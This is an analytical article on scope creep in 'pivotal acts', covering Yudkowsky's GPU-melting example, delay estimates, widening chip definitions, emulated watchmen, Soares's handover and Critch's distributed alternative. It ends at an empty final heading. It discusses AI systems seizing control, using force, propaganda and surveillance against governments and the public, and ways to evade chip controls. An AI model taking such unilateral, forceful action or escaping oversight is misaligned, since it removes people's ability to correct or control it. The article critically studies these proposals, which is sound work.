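# Scope creep in pivotal acts: from disabling AI chips to broad preventive control

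## What a pivotal act is and how its scope can grow

In the debate over AI risk, a pivotal act is a single large action that takes humanity off a path to catastrophe. Usually, one company or government uses a powerful AI to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), coined the term and gave the best-known example, destroying all the world's AI chips. That act targets only one kind of object, but it may not stay that narrow, because people can make new chips and preventing that requires someone to keep looking for them. Scope creep is the growth of a preventive measure beyond its original limits on how long it lasts, what it controls, whom it watches or what purposes it serves.

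An AI chip, often called a GPU (graphics processing unit), is a specialised processor that developers use by the thousand to train and run AI models. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as 3.5 × 7.1 (*Data-Centric AI Governance*, 2024), and the total over a training run measures how much computing went into a model. (FLOPS, with a capital S, means operations per second.) The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across all or nearly all cognitive tasks. For a draft treaty written at MIRI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as AI substantially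 smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues expect AGI to come first and worry that it could automate AI research, which would bring ASI sooner.

### Why stopping most projects may not be enough

The case for a pivotal act rests on the claim that more and more people will be able to build a catastrophic AI. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) argues that this will happen because GPUs are everywhere and researchers constantly improve and publish their algorithms. Two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, Yudkowsky expects five others to be able to do it, followed by weaker and weaker actors with a smaller share of the world's computing power. If the leaders all agree to hold back, they delay the danger but don't remove it unless progress in both hardware and software halts worldwide. It also doesn't help much for a careful developer to build only weak,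 harmless systems, because that does nothing to stop a competitor six months behind. So while only one or a few actors have AGI, one of them has to use it for something big enough to stop all the rest.

An invented example shows why partial success counts for so little here. Suppose twenty projects each have an independent 5% chance per year of building the fatal system. The chance that at least one does so within a year is about 64%. Shutting down fifteen of them cuts that to about 23%, but the chance that one of the remaining five builds it within ten years is still about 92%, so on these assumptions stopping three-quarters of the projects mostly just delays the outcome.

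The amount of time is guesswork. Yudkowsky gives no derivation for the two years and the five actors. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if the two countries made a pact without global enforcement, the next-closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They conclude that a halt "must extend to all countries", but they propose to achieve it by treaty. If any project anywhere could be fatal, prevention has to cover every project, but a further argument is needed to show that one actor should achieve this in a single act. Andrew Critch, for instance, accepts the need for a large change of course but objects, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, to having a single agent bring about all of it.

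The premise is also open to dispute. A laggard's ability to build a dangerous AI matters only if the rest of the world has no adequate defence by then. People who expect defences to keep pace can accept a few projects escaping control, but those who expect a single successful attack to be fatal will want the control to reach every project.

### A guarded term and its looser uses

Yudkowsky published his definition in 2015 on Arbital, an online encyclopedia with many entries on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend). It originally applied "pivotal" to any event that would make a large difference a billion years later, whether good or bad, including a hostile AI taking over the universe. This caused confusion, because people who asked how hard a pivotal act would be were nearly always asking about saving the world, and destroying it looks much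 easier. In November 2021 an editor, with Yudkowsky's agreement, rewrote the entry, *Pivotal act*, to reserve the term for actions that make "a large positive difference a billion years later". The bad events were renamed "existential catastrophes", and "astronomically significant event" now covered both kinds.

Yudkowsky also called it a "guarded" term, meaning one that people will be tempted to stretch. He worried that researchers would stretch it to get funding. A grant-seeker might write a paper on robotic lorries and unemployment, then argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries hostile, and that hostile countries start AI arms races. Each step may be true, but the paper is one small input among thousands. Arbital illustrates the difference between pivotal and merely helpful acts with a deck of cards in which the aces are superintelligences, red for good and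 black for fatal, and cards are dealt until an ace turns up. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 10% to 90% is pivotal, while one that raises it from 50% to 51% is very welcome but not pivotal.

The same page lists, among potential pivotal acts, a limited AI that prevents all hostile superintelligences from arising, "in the nice case, only temporarily" and with acceptable collateral damage. It lists a unified world government with a powerful monitoring regime for dangerous technologies only as a borderline case. The hope was evidently for an intervention that could end. But the billion-year standard favors a lasting one, because hostile superintelligences could arise again once a temporary block ends.

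That tension became explicit in 2022, when Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, complained in *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* that people were using the term for anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. One commenter replied that a delay of a few years does qualify if a second plan exists to turn those years into lasting safety. Without such a plan, the act has to be able to hold AGI back for as long as it takes, and the commenter placed Yudkowsky's own examples in this group. So on the strict definition, anyone who proposes a short intervention needs to explain what would happen during the delay, and anyone who can't is proposing a control with no fixed end.

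Another commenter wanted to drop the term, arguing that it pushes people towards heroic schemes. A nuclear power plant is safe because engineers intervene at many points and add layers of defence, and the commenter expected most AI safety to come from similar work. The reply was that a general rule about complex systems doesn't help people recognise an exception. Raemon took a middle position, saying that people who dislike the idea should not use it, but that a collection of vaguely helpful measures still has to add up to a way out of the danger. The layered approach also has a scope problem, because many small controls together can reach as far into ordinary life as one large one.

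In practice, people usually use the term in its looser sense. AISafety.info's *What are "pivotal acts"?* describes the typical meaning as a unilateral action, taken with powerful AI, that significantly reduces existential risk, usually by delaying AI progress or limiting who can build dangerous systems. Mayer (2023), in *Pivotal Acts might not be what You Think they are*, finds that some readers go further, many of them picturing someone deploying an AGI to take over the world. The looser sense is closer to most actual proposals, though the strict one is still useful for checking whether a proposal's effects would last long enough to matter.

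### Four questions to ask of a control

A control can be narrow in one respect and very wide in another, so "how far does it reach?" is really four questions.

The scope of a pivotal act can grow, first, in how long the control lasts. An attack on a set of buildings is over in a day, but a ban on rebuilding them must be enforced for as long as anyone might want to rebuild. The duration depends largely on whether the control has an exit condition, a stated test that ends or loosens it once met. If a measure is called temporary but has no exit condition, nobody can say what would end it.

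A pivotal act can also grow in what it covers. A rule about the largest clusters of AI chips affects a handful of firms, but it might later have to extend to smaller clusters, chip factories, algorithms, published research or, in the extreme case, home computers.

The third question, whom it watches, often has a different answer from the second. Inspectors can count chips in a data centre without learning much about anyone, but they have to watch people to find out whether anyone is working on a forbidden algorithm.

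Finally, the control can come to be used for other purposes, such as ordinary policing, commercial advantage, or tracking political opponents. The written rules are a poor guide to this kind of growth, because new uses generally appear after the system is in place.

### Two causes of growth

A control can grow for two different reasons. One is that its original aim requires it, because the forbidden thing has become easier to make or hide. US restrictions on pseudoephedrine, an ingredient of both common cold and allergy medicines and methamphetamine, are one example. The states and then the federal government restricted its sale from 2004, and meth lab incidents fell from over 24,000 in 2004 to about 7,000 in 2007, according to the US Government Accountability Office. By the end of 2010 the number was back above 15,000. A new technique let people cook the drug in a single two-litre plastic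 bottle, and organisers had begun sending groups of buyers from shop to shop, each buying the legal maximum.

Some states responded with electronic systems that linked pharmacies' records and blocked purchases over the limit. The group buyers evaded these too, and GAO's *Drug Control* (2013) concludes that the tracking had not reduced lab incidents. Incidents did fall in Oregon and Mississippi, which required a prescription. The aim was still to stop people making methamphetamine, but someone with a blocked nose might now have to see a doctor or have their details recorded in a database that police could access before buying the medicine.

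Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls about threefold each year as algorithms improve. At that rate, a level of ability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to reach today would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, and an inspectorate would have to monitor clusters 243 times smaller to keep preventing it. They write that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try.

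Officials can also claim this kind of necessity when little has changed. Markus Naarttijärvi's *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (2022) describes surveillance powers whose purpose stays much the same while their safeguards weaken. Lawmakers grant a power with strict limits, and later someone argues that the limits make it work badly. This looks like the cold-medicine case, but we can tell them apart by asking whether the forbidden thing has become easier to make or hide, or whether officials merely find the restrictions inconvenient.

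The other cause of growth is function creep, in which people find new uses for a control that already serves its aim. In *The concept of function creep*, the legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops (2021) noticed that hundreds of publications a year used the phrase but none had analysed it. Koops defines it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". Systems acquire new functions all the time, and people often call that innovation. Koops calls it function creep when the system has become a different kind of thing without anyone properly acknowledging it, so the debate that ought to have taken place hasn't. Calling something function creep is therefore partly a demand for that debate. Koops had data systems in mind, but the idea applies easily to legal powers and bodies of inspectors.

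Singapore's Covid-19 contact tracing is a clear case of scope growing. The TraceTogether app and token recorded which people had been near one another. The government's privacy statement had told users that the data would serve only for contact tracing, as Reuters reported in *Singapore COVID-19 contact-tracing data accessible to police* (2021). On 4 January 2021 a minister of state, Desmond Tan, confirmed in *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data Will Be Used* that the police could obtain it for criminal investigations. This use had been possible from the start, because the existing criminal procedure code let the police demand any data. Within a month the government introduced a bill, summarised in MDDI's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act On The Use Of Personal Digital* (2021), that wrote police use into law but restricted it to seven categories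 of serious offence. The bill also set prison terms for misuse, and the government promised to delete the data after the pandemic. By then over 80% of the population had the app or the token.

The two causes support different objections. Growth of the first kind counts against the logic of a plan. If the forbidden AI gets easier to build every year, even inspectors who never leak a file or do a favour for the police will have to extend their searches every year or give up on the aim. Better oversight can't prevent this, because it follows from the goal and the state of technology. An honest proposal would include the later, wider control among its drawbacks from the beginning.

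Some institutions resist function creep better than others. Deletion dates, separate databases, courts and penalties for misuse can all limit it, so a critic has to show that they would fail in the case at hand. Scher and colleagues concede that parts of their treaty, such as the tracking of researchers, could enable authoritarian abuse. They propose narrow legal powers, multilateral control and transparency to guard against this, and argue that an unchecked race to ASI would concentrate power far more. None of these measures addresses the threefold yearly fall in computing needs. For that they propose restricting research on algorithms, which would avoid the need to inspect home computers but would subject researchers to inspection.

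The first cause can also contribute to the second. An ordinary detective has little use for a register of a few hundred data centres, but many officials with no concern for AI would be interested in one that listed everyone who owns a capable computer.

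## Destroying all AI chips, once or permanently

In Yudkowsky's best-known example, a developer uses its AGI to build molecule-sized machines that copy themselves, spread through the open air and melt every GPU on Earth, but do nothing else. This plan runs into difficulties once people start making GPUs again.

### Why the example is so drastic

*AGI Ruin* uses the example to argue that nothing milder would work. Many people hope for what Yudkowsky calls a "pivotal weak act", something an AI could do while still too weak to be dangerous that would stop every other project from destroying the world. Yudkowsky thinks no such act exists. A developer who wants to stop everyone else faces rivals who are about as capable and don't want to stop. If people could think of a way to stop them, they could do it now, without AGI. Since they can't, the AI has to be able to do things its makers could not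 have worked out, and an AI with that ability is strong enough to be dangerous.

Setting GPT-4 loose on Twitter to argue with people using the scientific literature fails this test. Yudkowsky grants that this would be "cool", but it would not stop Facebook AI Research, the essay's stock example of a careless competitor, from destroying the world six months later. Even if someone stopped Facebook, an open-source group might do the same thing a year later, whereas melting the GPUs would stop both.

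The AI could not practise, either. It could not be allowed a million failed attempts at building nanotechnology, and people would notice a failed attempt to burn the world's GPUs. So the AI would have to behave well in a situation unlike anything in its training, which is a large part of why Yudkowsky thinks alignment is so hard. In the essay, he says he would accept an AGI that performs the task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. By that standard, a lasting ban on fast computers or an inspector in every office is a minor harm, so the argument gives its supporters little reason to keep the act small.

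Yudkowsky also says that burning all GPUs is only an illustration. He thinks a real developer should do something else, because the machines would have to navigate an enormously complicated environment, making the task needlessly difficult to align. He believes that every known pivotal act lies outside the Overton window, the range of ideas that people can respectably discuss in politics, so he offers one that he can disown when somebody takes offence, by calling it "a mild overestimate" of the power required.

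This makes the example hard to criticise. Engineering objections to the nanomachines don't count for much, because Yudkowsky agrees with them. The essay never describes the act he would prefer, so nobody can check how far its scope would spread. But some objections apply to any replacement, because any first step has to keep half a dozen other developers from building AGI in the following year and the year after that.

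### What a single burn would buy

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Gain of Function Ban as Practice-Run/Learning for relevant AI Bans* asked what the team would do once it had melted the GPUs. The commenter argued that every government would treat the team as an enemy. Unless the team could defend itself, governments would destroy it, rebuild their GPU factories and carry on as before in a more hostile world. Another commenter replied that melting the GPUs would not be a pivotal act by itself, and that something would also have to prevent people from building new ones.

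A rough estimate supports that reply. Burning the chips would leave the factories intact. Assume, for illustration, that the world's stock of AI chips had been doubling every year and that few old ones had been discarded. Half the stock would then be less than a year old, so the factories could replace all of it in two years at the past year's rate of output, or in one year if output kept doubling. A government that wanted to race would not wait for the full stock to be replaced. If the leading project had been using 5% of the world's chips, a state that could give it the factories' entire output could re-equip it in about five weeks, plus installation time.

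Destroying the factories as well would gain more time. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024, so three to four years is a reasonable guess for one factory. Replacing all the factories at once would take longer, because chipmakers would all be waiting for the same specialised machines from a few suppliers. If we allow five years for that and up to two more to rebuild the stock of chips, the total is about seven years.

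Researchers would keep improving algorithms in the meantime, though. At the threefold yearly rate that Scher and colleagues cite, after five years almost none of the old stock would need to be replaced. Progress would surely be slower than that, because researchers find better algorithms largely by running experiments on AI chips, which would have been destroyed. But even if those five years brought only two years' worth of progress, a ninth of the old stock would be enough, and the new factories could produce that in under three months. So the harsher act would probably delay AGI by about five to seven years, and burning the chips alone would delay it by two at most.

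The value of this delay depends on how soon one expects a fatal AI otherwise. Someone who thinks a fatal AI is a year away would get several times as long to work on alignment. But the people who destroyed the chips might not be able to use the time. Unless a major government had backed them, the nearest one would probably arrest them for destroying an enormous amount of other people's property and use their AGI for its own goals.

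A single burn would be over quickly and leave no inspectors behind, but it would affect far more people than those building AGI. Gamers, film studios and scientists with no interest in AGI also own GPUs, and the machines would have to search every home and laboratory on Earth to find them all.

### A burn that never stops

Because destroying all GPUs once would achieve so little, defenders usually have a permanent version in mind. The machines would remain after the first burn and melt new GPUs as they appear, or at least prevent anyone from assembling a system with more than one networked GPU. This would suspend AGI development until somebody lifted the block. The block would have no end date or exit condition unless the people who control the machines announced one.

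Imagining nanomachines also makes it easy to overlook how much labour enforcement takes. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, another LessWrong post, assumes that AI will improve fairly gradually and that the first AGI will therefore be unable to build anything of the kind. It would have to break into rivals' computers, sabotage their projects, and then carry out "elaborate monitoring to prevent new ones". In that case, a single burn could hardly be separated from ongoing enforcement. A cyberattack can't reach spare chips in a warehouse or a backup on a disconnected drive, so the victims could start again within weeks and the monitoring would have to begin almost at once. The post adds that such an attempt could fail or escalate into a nuclear war.

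A reader of that post pointed out that people use "pivotal act" for two different achievements: gaining control over the world forever, and preventing any other AGI from gaining it for the foreseeable future. The reader thought the second might be much easier. The case for destroying AI chips permanently depends on this being true, because the act is supposed to block one technology and leave everything else alone. Critics think that anyone who kept up the block for decades would have to control most other things as well.

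### What counts as a GPU

A machine that melts GPUs needs a rule for recognising them, and chip designers can work out that rule. In the LessWrong discussion, the commenter who had asked about the day after expected people to get around the machines' definition of a GPU. Each workaround would require extending the scope of the intervention in a different way.

The obvious rule would be to destroy all GPUs, but this would miss the chips Google designs and uses to train its models, called TPUs. The machines would have to destroy AI accelerators in general. Designers could then find out which features the machines look for and make an accelerator that resembles an ordinary processor.

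To catch that, the enforcer could ignore a chip's design and go by its speed. Suppose the machines melt anything that performs more than 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is roughly what one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do. People could respond by connecting a hundred processors that each manage 10¹³. Passing data between the processors would lose some speed, but it can be done. Volunteers have linked home computers over the internet for scientific projects such as SETI@home, which searched radio signals for signs of extraterrestrial life. So the rule would have to cover networks too. An enforcer can tell how fast a chip is by examining it, but to find out whether the chip belongs to a forbidden cluster, the enforcer has to monitor its communications with other machines, possibly in other countries.

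The next substitute is the CPU, the general-purpose processor in every computer. By one rough estimate, CPUs are about twenty times worse than GPUs at training AI. At the rate given earlier, better algorithms would make up that difference in about three years, though it would take much longer if research slowed drastically without GPUs. The rule would then have to extend to large collections of CPUs, including the data centres that banks, hospitals and shops depend on. With enough further progress, a single good home computer could train dangerous AI, and no definition could separate dangerous hardware from ordinary hardware. The enforcer could ban capable computers, watch how people use them, or let the act lapse.

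An enforcer could skip all these steps by destroying every computer at the start, which would certainly stop AGI. Destroying only some kinds of computer is a compromise, because each additional kind that the machines destroy delays AGI further but also does more damage to supply chains, medicine and everything else that runs on computers.

The same problem arises without nanomachines, which is why *Comments on Manheim’s “What’s in a Pause?”* objects to calling a proposed AI ban "targeted". Yudkowsky evidently agrees, since *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, his 2023 appeal to governments in TIME, calls for lowering the legal ceiling on training over the years as algorithms get more efficient. Legislators can lower a ceiling openly, after a debate, but no such procedure exists for changing a swarm of nanomachines that is already in the air.

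In *AI doomers will doom us*, Haldar describes how far enforcement would have to expand. Enforcers would have to look inside every data centre, and manufacturers would have to build tamper-proof GPUs that report suspicious training runs. Since people could train on CPUs instead, enforcers would also have to monitor all computing and end encryption. They would then have to station inspectors in every chip factory and search for small secret ones.

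Some of these steps are better supported than others. The step from GPUs to CPUs follows from what the hardware can do. A secret factory for advanced chips is hard to imagine, given what such plants cost and how few companies can equip them. The end of encryption doesn't immediately follow either, because an inspector can often detect a very large computation from its electricity use and hardware purchases without reading the data. That method fails when the dangerous computation is small, so the critic may turn out to be right about encryption later.

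A better defense of permanently destroying AI chips is that it would slow the progress that is expected to make it ineffective. Researchers who could train only on slow processors would learn less each year. Investors would be reluctant to fund an AI chip factory whose products might be destroyed. Engineers who know how to build large clusters would retire without training successors. Somebody might eventually collect enough CPUs to get around the ban, but perhaps only after many decades, and we don't usually reject a safety measure because it is temporary.

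This seems right, and it means the definition might have to widen every ten or twenty years instead of every two or three. But it relies on ordinary processors staying slow, and people would still want faster phones, better games and more accurate weather forecasts. Every improvement made for those reasons would also bring AGI closer, so the enforcer would eventually have to either accept the improvements or restrict them too.

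It also matters who can change the definition of an AI chip. If the builders fix it at launch, the machines can't serve any new purpose, but evaders have unlimited time to find a way around it. If a person or committee can update it, the act can keep up with evaders, but whoever controls the updates can also add items that have nothing to do with AI.

### From burning chips to governing the world

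The commenter who asked about the day after concluded that any true pivotal act would require the team to become "an AGI-powered world government". The commenter reasoned that governments would try to undo the act, so the team's AI would have to be able to defeat every army. Defeating them would leave the world in chaos, so the team would then have to govern or persuade the existing governments to go along with its agenda.

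The other commenter suggested that an AGI might use propaganda to make governments accept the ban without fighting. Alternatively, it might release machines that destroy GPUs, are extremely hard to eradicate and otherwise do very little. The first commenter answered that a team which controls what every government believes is already a world government, and that people would eventually evade the machines.

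A team that enforces a single prohibition would act as a "world government" on one question, which it would settle for everybody, by force and without appeal, though it wouldn't collect taxes or run schools. That question would get larger each time the definition of a GPU widened. The commenter also raised a point about alignment that may be a stronger objection to the plan. People proposed pivotal acts partly because an AI should be easier to align for a limited task than for a general one. An AI that has to hold off every army and keep society from collapsing no longer has a limited task, and the commenter doubted that it would be much easier to build than a fully aligned one.

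Self-defence would also bring new uses for the machines within the first week, an example of the function creep described in the first section. A swarm that can find and melt GPUs could probably melt other things with little extra work, so a team facing an invasion could threaten to melt the invader's tanks. Defenders of the plan have similarly argued that larger powers would hesitate to threaten a small country that shelters the team, because its ally could melt whatever it chose. They may well be right, but this protection would depend on everyone knowing that the machines can melt more than GPUs.

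*What an aligned ASI that is about to foom should do*, posted in 2025 by a member of the Existential Risk Observatory, makes the most severe version of this criticism. ("Foom" is jargon for an AI improving itself extremely fast, and the Observatory is a group that tries to warn the public about AI.) The author thinks the debate has paid too much attention to hardware and too little to people, who could simply make new GPUs. If nobody explains to people why they mustn't, they will rise up against the restriction, and whoever enforces it must suppress them forever. The author calls this the unstated part of the act, and argues that the GPUs hardly matter because an ASI that is suppressing humanity anyway has countless ways to prevent a rival AI.

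The author instead proposes a "gentle foom", in which an aligned ASI would demonstrate its abilities without harming anyone, tell people about the danger and how to regulate it, and switch itself off. People would then choose whether to regulate.

This criticism is right that the enforcement would fall on people, but the post doesn't give enough support for "for ever". That claim assumes that the enforcer explains nothing and that people go on wanting what it forbids. Populations have put up with many bans whose reasons they accept, and a team with an AGI could at least try to explain itself. The gentle alternative also needs enforcement. Even if 95% of people choose regulation, someone has to stop the other 5% from building ASI, and the widening definition of a GPU would be as much of a problem for an elected regulator as for a swarm of machines. The real advantage of the alternative is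 that the public could argue over each extension and vote out the people responsible. It also carries a considerable risk, since some of those watching the demonstration would decide they want an ASI of their own.

### Buying time

The usual defence is that the act has to last only until researchers know how to align an ASI, which would give the control an end point. A commenter made this argument under the Observatory member's post. The author replied that somebody must already understand alignment reasonably well to carry out a pivotal act, or the first powerful AI would kill everyone. Even when researchers understand alignment better, someone will still have to make sure that nobody builds an unaligned ASI.

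That last point is a serious problem for the defence, because a published method of building safe ASI doesn't oblige anyone to use it. If the unsafe version is cheaper or quicker to build, some people will be tempted to build it, so the control has to continue even after alignment is solved. It could end if the unsafe version stopped being dangerous, for instance because aligned AIs could reliably defend everyone against it. That is a good exit condition, but it is much more demanding than solving alignment and may never be met.

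*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* sets out a hopeful scenario with a different ending. In it, the first people to talk with a superhuman AGI are alarmed enough to declare a worldwide moratorium, share the benefits to win over other governments, and use their AGI to enforce the moratorium with as little force as possible. They would then work out how to give an AI good values and hand over to a "sovereign" ASI, one that acts on its own judgement, before somebody ruthless took charge of the enforcement. The ASI would permanently replace the moratorium. The Observatory member wants to avoid that outcome, because an ASI that enforced one set of values would have to suppress everyone who disagreed, and nobody could correct it afterwards.

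### Fast researchers as watchmen

In a reply to Critch, Rob Bensinger of MIRI suggested a less destructive example. A developer would use its AGI to make emulations (detailed software copies of human brains) and run thousands of copies of the best thinkers at very high speed. The emulations could monitor AGI projects around the world and intervene locally before anything dangerous happened, without the need to destroy property on a massive scale.

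The emulations' speed would be an advantage. In a related example from Arbital, fifty emulated researchers run 10,000 times faster than normal. Each would do about 27 years of thinking in a day, and a competitor six months behind would seem 5,000 years behind. The emulations could deliberate at length about cases that a human agency would have to decide overnight. They could also act against only a few dangerous projects and leave all other GPUs alone, so this plan would cover far less than burning every GPU.

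Bensinger's plan openly calls for continuing surveillance, and of far more people. Five thousand emulations running at the speed given on Arbital would do as much work as fifty million people, more than any security service has ever employed. However fast they thought, they would still need information from data centres, chip makers, messages between researchers and perhaps cameras, all of it arriving at ordinary speed. Someone would have to install those sources or break into them. The plan would work better the more the emulations could see, so they would always have a reason to ask for more access.

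The plan has technical problems too. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter reported that someone at MIRI thought a similar idea was unworkable. In that version, emulated people would think for a thousand subjective years and hopefully find a solution. Another commenter gave what they called the standard objection, that a computer that can run human minds at that speed can also run AI that is at least as capable, so dangerous AI would arrive first. A third proposed that a limited AI could design the fast computers, but thought the neuroscience would be harder because an AI capable of it would have to be quite general. If these doubts are justified, a developer who had planned on emulations might have to rely on human inspectors or ordinary AI systems, which would need the same information and have much less time to think about it.

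### Ending the danger and handing back the decisions

Nate Soares, who was running MIRI at the time, also addresses the worry that a small group carrying out a pivotal act would have too much control over humanity's fate in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022). He would prefer a competent worldwide collaboration but doesn't expect one, so he thinks the job falls to whoever is in a position to do it. He argues that the group should end the immediate danger, make no lasting decisions before then, and afterwards pass the question of what to do with the future to some healthy process that leaves room for moral growth. He thinks nobody today should fix humanity's morals in place, for the same reason that the Romans shouldn't have done so 2,000 years ago if they had been able to.

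Soares is fairly confident that the handover would go well, because alignment researchers have thought about it for a long time, most people would on reflection want to leave room for moral progress, and a group capable enough to solve alignment would probably be sane enough to give up its power. This is reassuring only if such a group is the first able to perform the act. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* predicts that the people in charge of AGI projects will like power and build AIs that obey them, and one reader of that post feared that the worst person might perform the act instead of the best.

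If the right group gets there first, Soares has given a good answer about who shapes the future, but has not said how the enforcement ends. If GPUs or algorithms are still dangerous when the group steps down, the new process inherits the machines or emulations. If it can switch them off, the danger may return when it does, in which case the group has only postponed it. If it can't, the group has made a lasting decision for everyone who will ever live about what they may build and who may check on them. Soares could reply that any sensible process would choose to keep the protection, and that with help from aligned AIs it might soon find a better one. That is plausible, but the essay never mentions a test for when the protection may end.

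### AGI on a home computer

In the comments below the essay, one commenter wrote that planning for a pivotal act was dangerous and that an international agreement looked like the least bad option. Bensinger, who had helped edit the essay, raised the hardest case in reply. He said that chips will get cheaper and training more efficient until individuals can train a world-destroying AGI on a mass-market personal computer, and he asked how the commenter would prevent that or make sure that things went well anyway.

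The commenter accepted the premise and added that people might not have to train such an AI at all, because they could run a copy stolen from its developer. Running a finished model takes much less computing than training it, so a limit on training would not help here. But the commenter expected the ability to spread as many other technologies have, from major states to smaller states and large companies, then to smaller and smaller groups, and finally to individuals. Controls would follow in the same order. The major states would first agree among themselves, then there would be treaties against proliferation, and eventually regulation and surveillance would be needed to stop companies and individuals.

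So an opponent of pivotal acts who starts from a treaty also ends up with surveillance of individuals. This suggests that the technology would make surveillance spread from states to individuals under any plan that tries to prevent every dangerous AI. Under Bensinger's own plan, emulations that intervene precisely against a dozen laboratories would, at this stage, have to monitor everyone who owns a decent computer, and a local intervention could mean entering somebody's home.

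The two then disagreed about how long governance would take. Bensinger pointed out that less than a year passed between when no AI could beat a professional Go player and when no human could beat the best AI. Bensinger expected a similarly short period in science, perhaps one year and at most about five, while most hopes for governance seemed to require about fifty. The commenter thought fifty was too pessimistic. Strategists had largely worked out nuclear deterrence by around 1960, and the superpowers signed an arms control agreement based on it in 1972. Britain proposed a ban on biological weapons in 1968, and states signed one in 1972. New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, took about two years.

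These examples show that governments can sometimes agree within five years, although the first took twelve counting from the original idea. They are less helpful for the later stages. New START bound two governments that each knew roughly what the other had, and neither had to worry about a private citizen building a missile at home. A treaty could stop the major powers in time and still leave the world with no acceptable way to deal with personal computers.

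It might not be necessary to inspect home computers. Governments and large companies will probably have much stronger AI than any individual, and they might be able to contain a home-made AGI after someone has switched it on, by denying it money and equipment and exposing its plans. But this works only if an AGI needs resources or human help to do serious harm, and if the defenders notice it before it gets them. Yudkowsky doesn't think either condition holds, and *AGI Ruin* describes an AI that needs only an internet connection, a company that makes proteins to order and one person willing to mix them in a beaker.

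## Critch's distributed alternative and its "AI immune system"

AI researcher Andrew Critch first argued against having a single agent bring about the whole change of course in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, in April 2022. Two months later, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he proposed that many states and companies each do part of the work, which he calls a pivotal process. His example is an "AI immune system" that would disable computers running rogue AI wherever they are. This system need not put anyone in charge of the world, but somebody would still have to look for the rogue AI.

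### The harm done by planning to act alone

Critch criticizes companies that intend to use AGI to shut down all their rivals by force. By force he means violating private property or the norms of public communication, or threatening to. Such a company might wipe its rivals' data, destroy their hardware with tiny robots, flood the media with campaigns to get them closed down legally, or demonstrate a weapon and tell them to stop "or else". *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* argues that this intention alone does damage, years before anyone has AGI.

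The company has to hire people who will put up with treating the rest of the world as opponents, and neighbouring institutions will stop wanting to work with them. Hostility also develops inside the company. As it grows, employees no longer all know one another, some leave for competitors, and a recruit who doubts the plan starts to look like someone who might betray it. If the team obtains a powerful technology, its members will feel pressure to use it before competitors can shut them down or defend themselves, and may act rashly in a way that makes extinction more likely.

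Competitors would hear of the plan, if only because staff change jobs. They would conclude that the winner takes everything, so they would race harder and take less care. They might also fear for their own safety, since a raid on their hardware could go wrong and injure them. Critch's second post adds that a chief executive should be nervous about employing people who favor such a plan, because one of them might slip out with a thumb drive and use an AGI against the company in the name of some greater good.

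These are predictions, and Critch gives no example of a company that has gone through all this. One commenter thought a company's initial plan would hardly matter, because once it had an aligned AGI, it would ask the AGI what to do and be persuaded to carry out a pivotal act only if that were best, whatever it had planned. The commenter argued that rivals can foresee this, so a company's stated intentions shouldn't affect how hard they race. But most of the harms Critch lists would come before there is an AGI to ask. Rivals who accepted the commenter's reasoning would also have grounds to fear every company close to AGI, including those that had renounced pivotal acts.

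The distrust inside the company would probably also lead the team to monitor its own employees long before it monitored anyone else, because a leak could ruin its plan to disable everyone else's computers.

### Whether the first developer has to stop the rest

Dozens of people had presented Critch with a simple version of Yudkowsky's argument. They argued that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the first group to build a safe AGI let other projects continue, one of them would probably build an unsafe one eventually. They concluded that the first group should use its AGI to destroy the other projects' hardware.

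Critch accepts both premises, except that he would say "the world allows" the other projects to continue rather than "the group allows" it. His objection is mostly that the world can therefore stop them, so the group doesn't have to do it alone at the last minute. Well before AGI, a company will probably have systems with abilities that influential outsiders thought impossible or harmless. The company can show them the evidence, and they can help regulate AI.

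A commenter on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, replied that supporters of pivotal acts aren't committing a fallacy, just much more pessimistic about persuading global institutions. The commenter added that "humanity should do X" is not a plan. Others pointed to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. The world had not banned it despite plenty of regulatory ideas and frightening demonstrations, even though it has far less commercial value than AI. One of these critics thought that aiming for a unilateral act raised the chance of success by several orders of magnitude, even after allowing for other people's reactions, but offered no calculation.

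Later events have supported Critch more than these commenters expected. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes US officials and federal agencies coming to accept safety concerns that the administration had earlier dismissed, as models became more capable and dangerous. In July 2026, more than 1,200 workers at Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked the US government to help build a plan to slow AI down (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

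A government persuaded that AI is dangerous may still not join a shared plan, though. The British government rejected calls for an AI "kill switch" in September 2026. The headline of Hale (2026), *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, quotes the objection that the superintelligences would come from the United States regardless. That is a good reason to get every country to take part, but it also gives any one country an excuse to wait.

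A government might also decide to act alone. In *Government control of AI has begun*, Hashim criticises the White House for deciding by itself who gets access to dangerous AI capabilities, and warns Trump's supporters that they won't enjoy the same discretion under a Democrat. Critch's plan relies on "neutral" outsiders, and some of them may stop being neutral once they see what the technology can do.

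### Who should be able to destroy hardware

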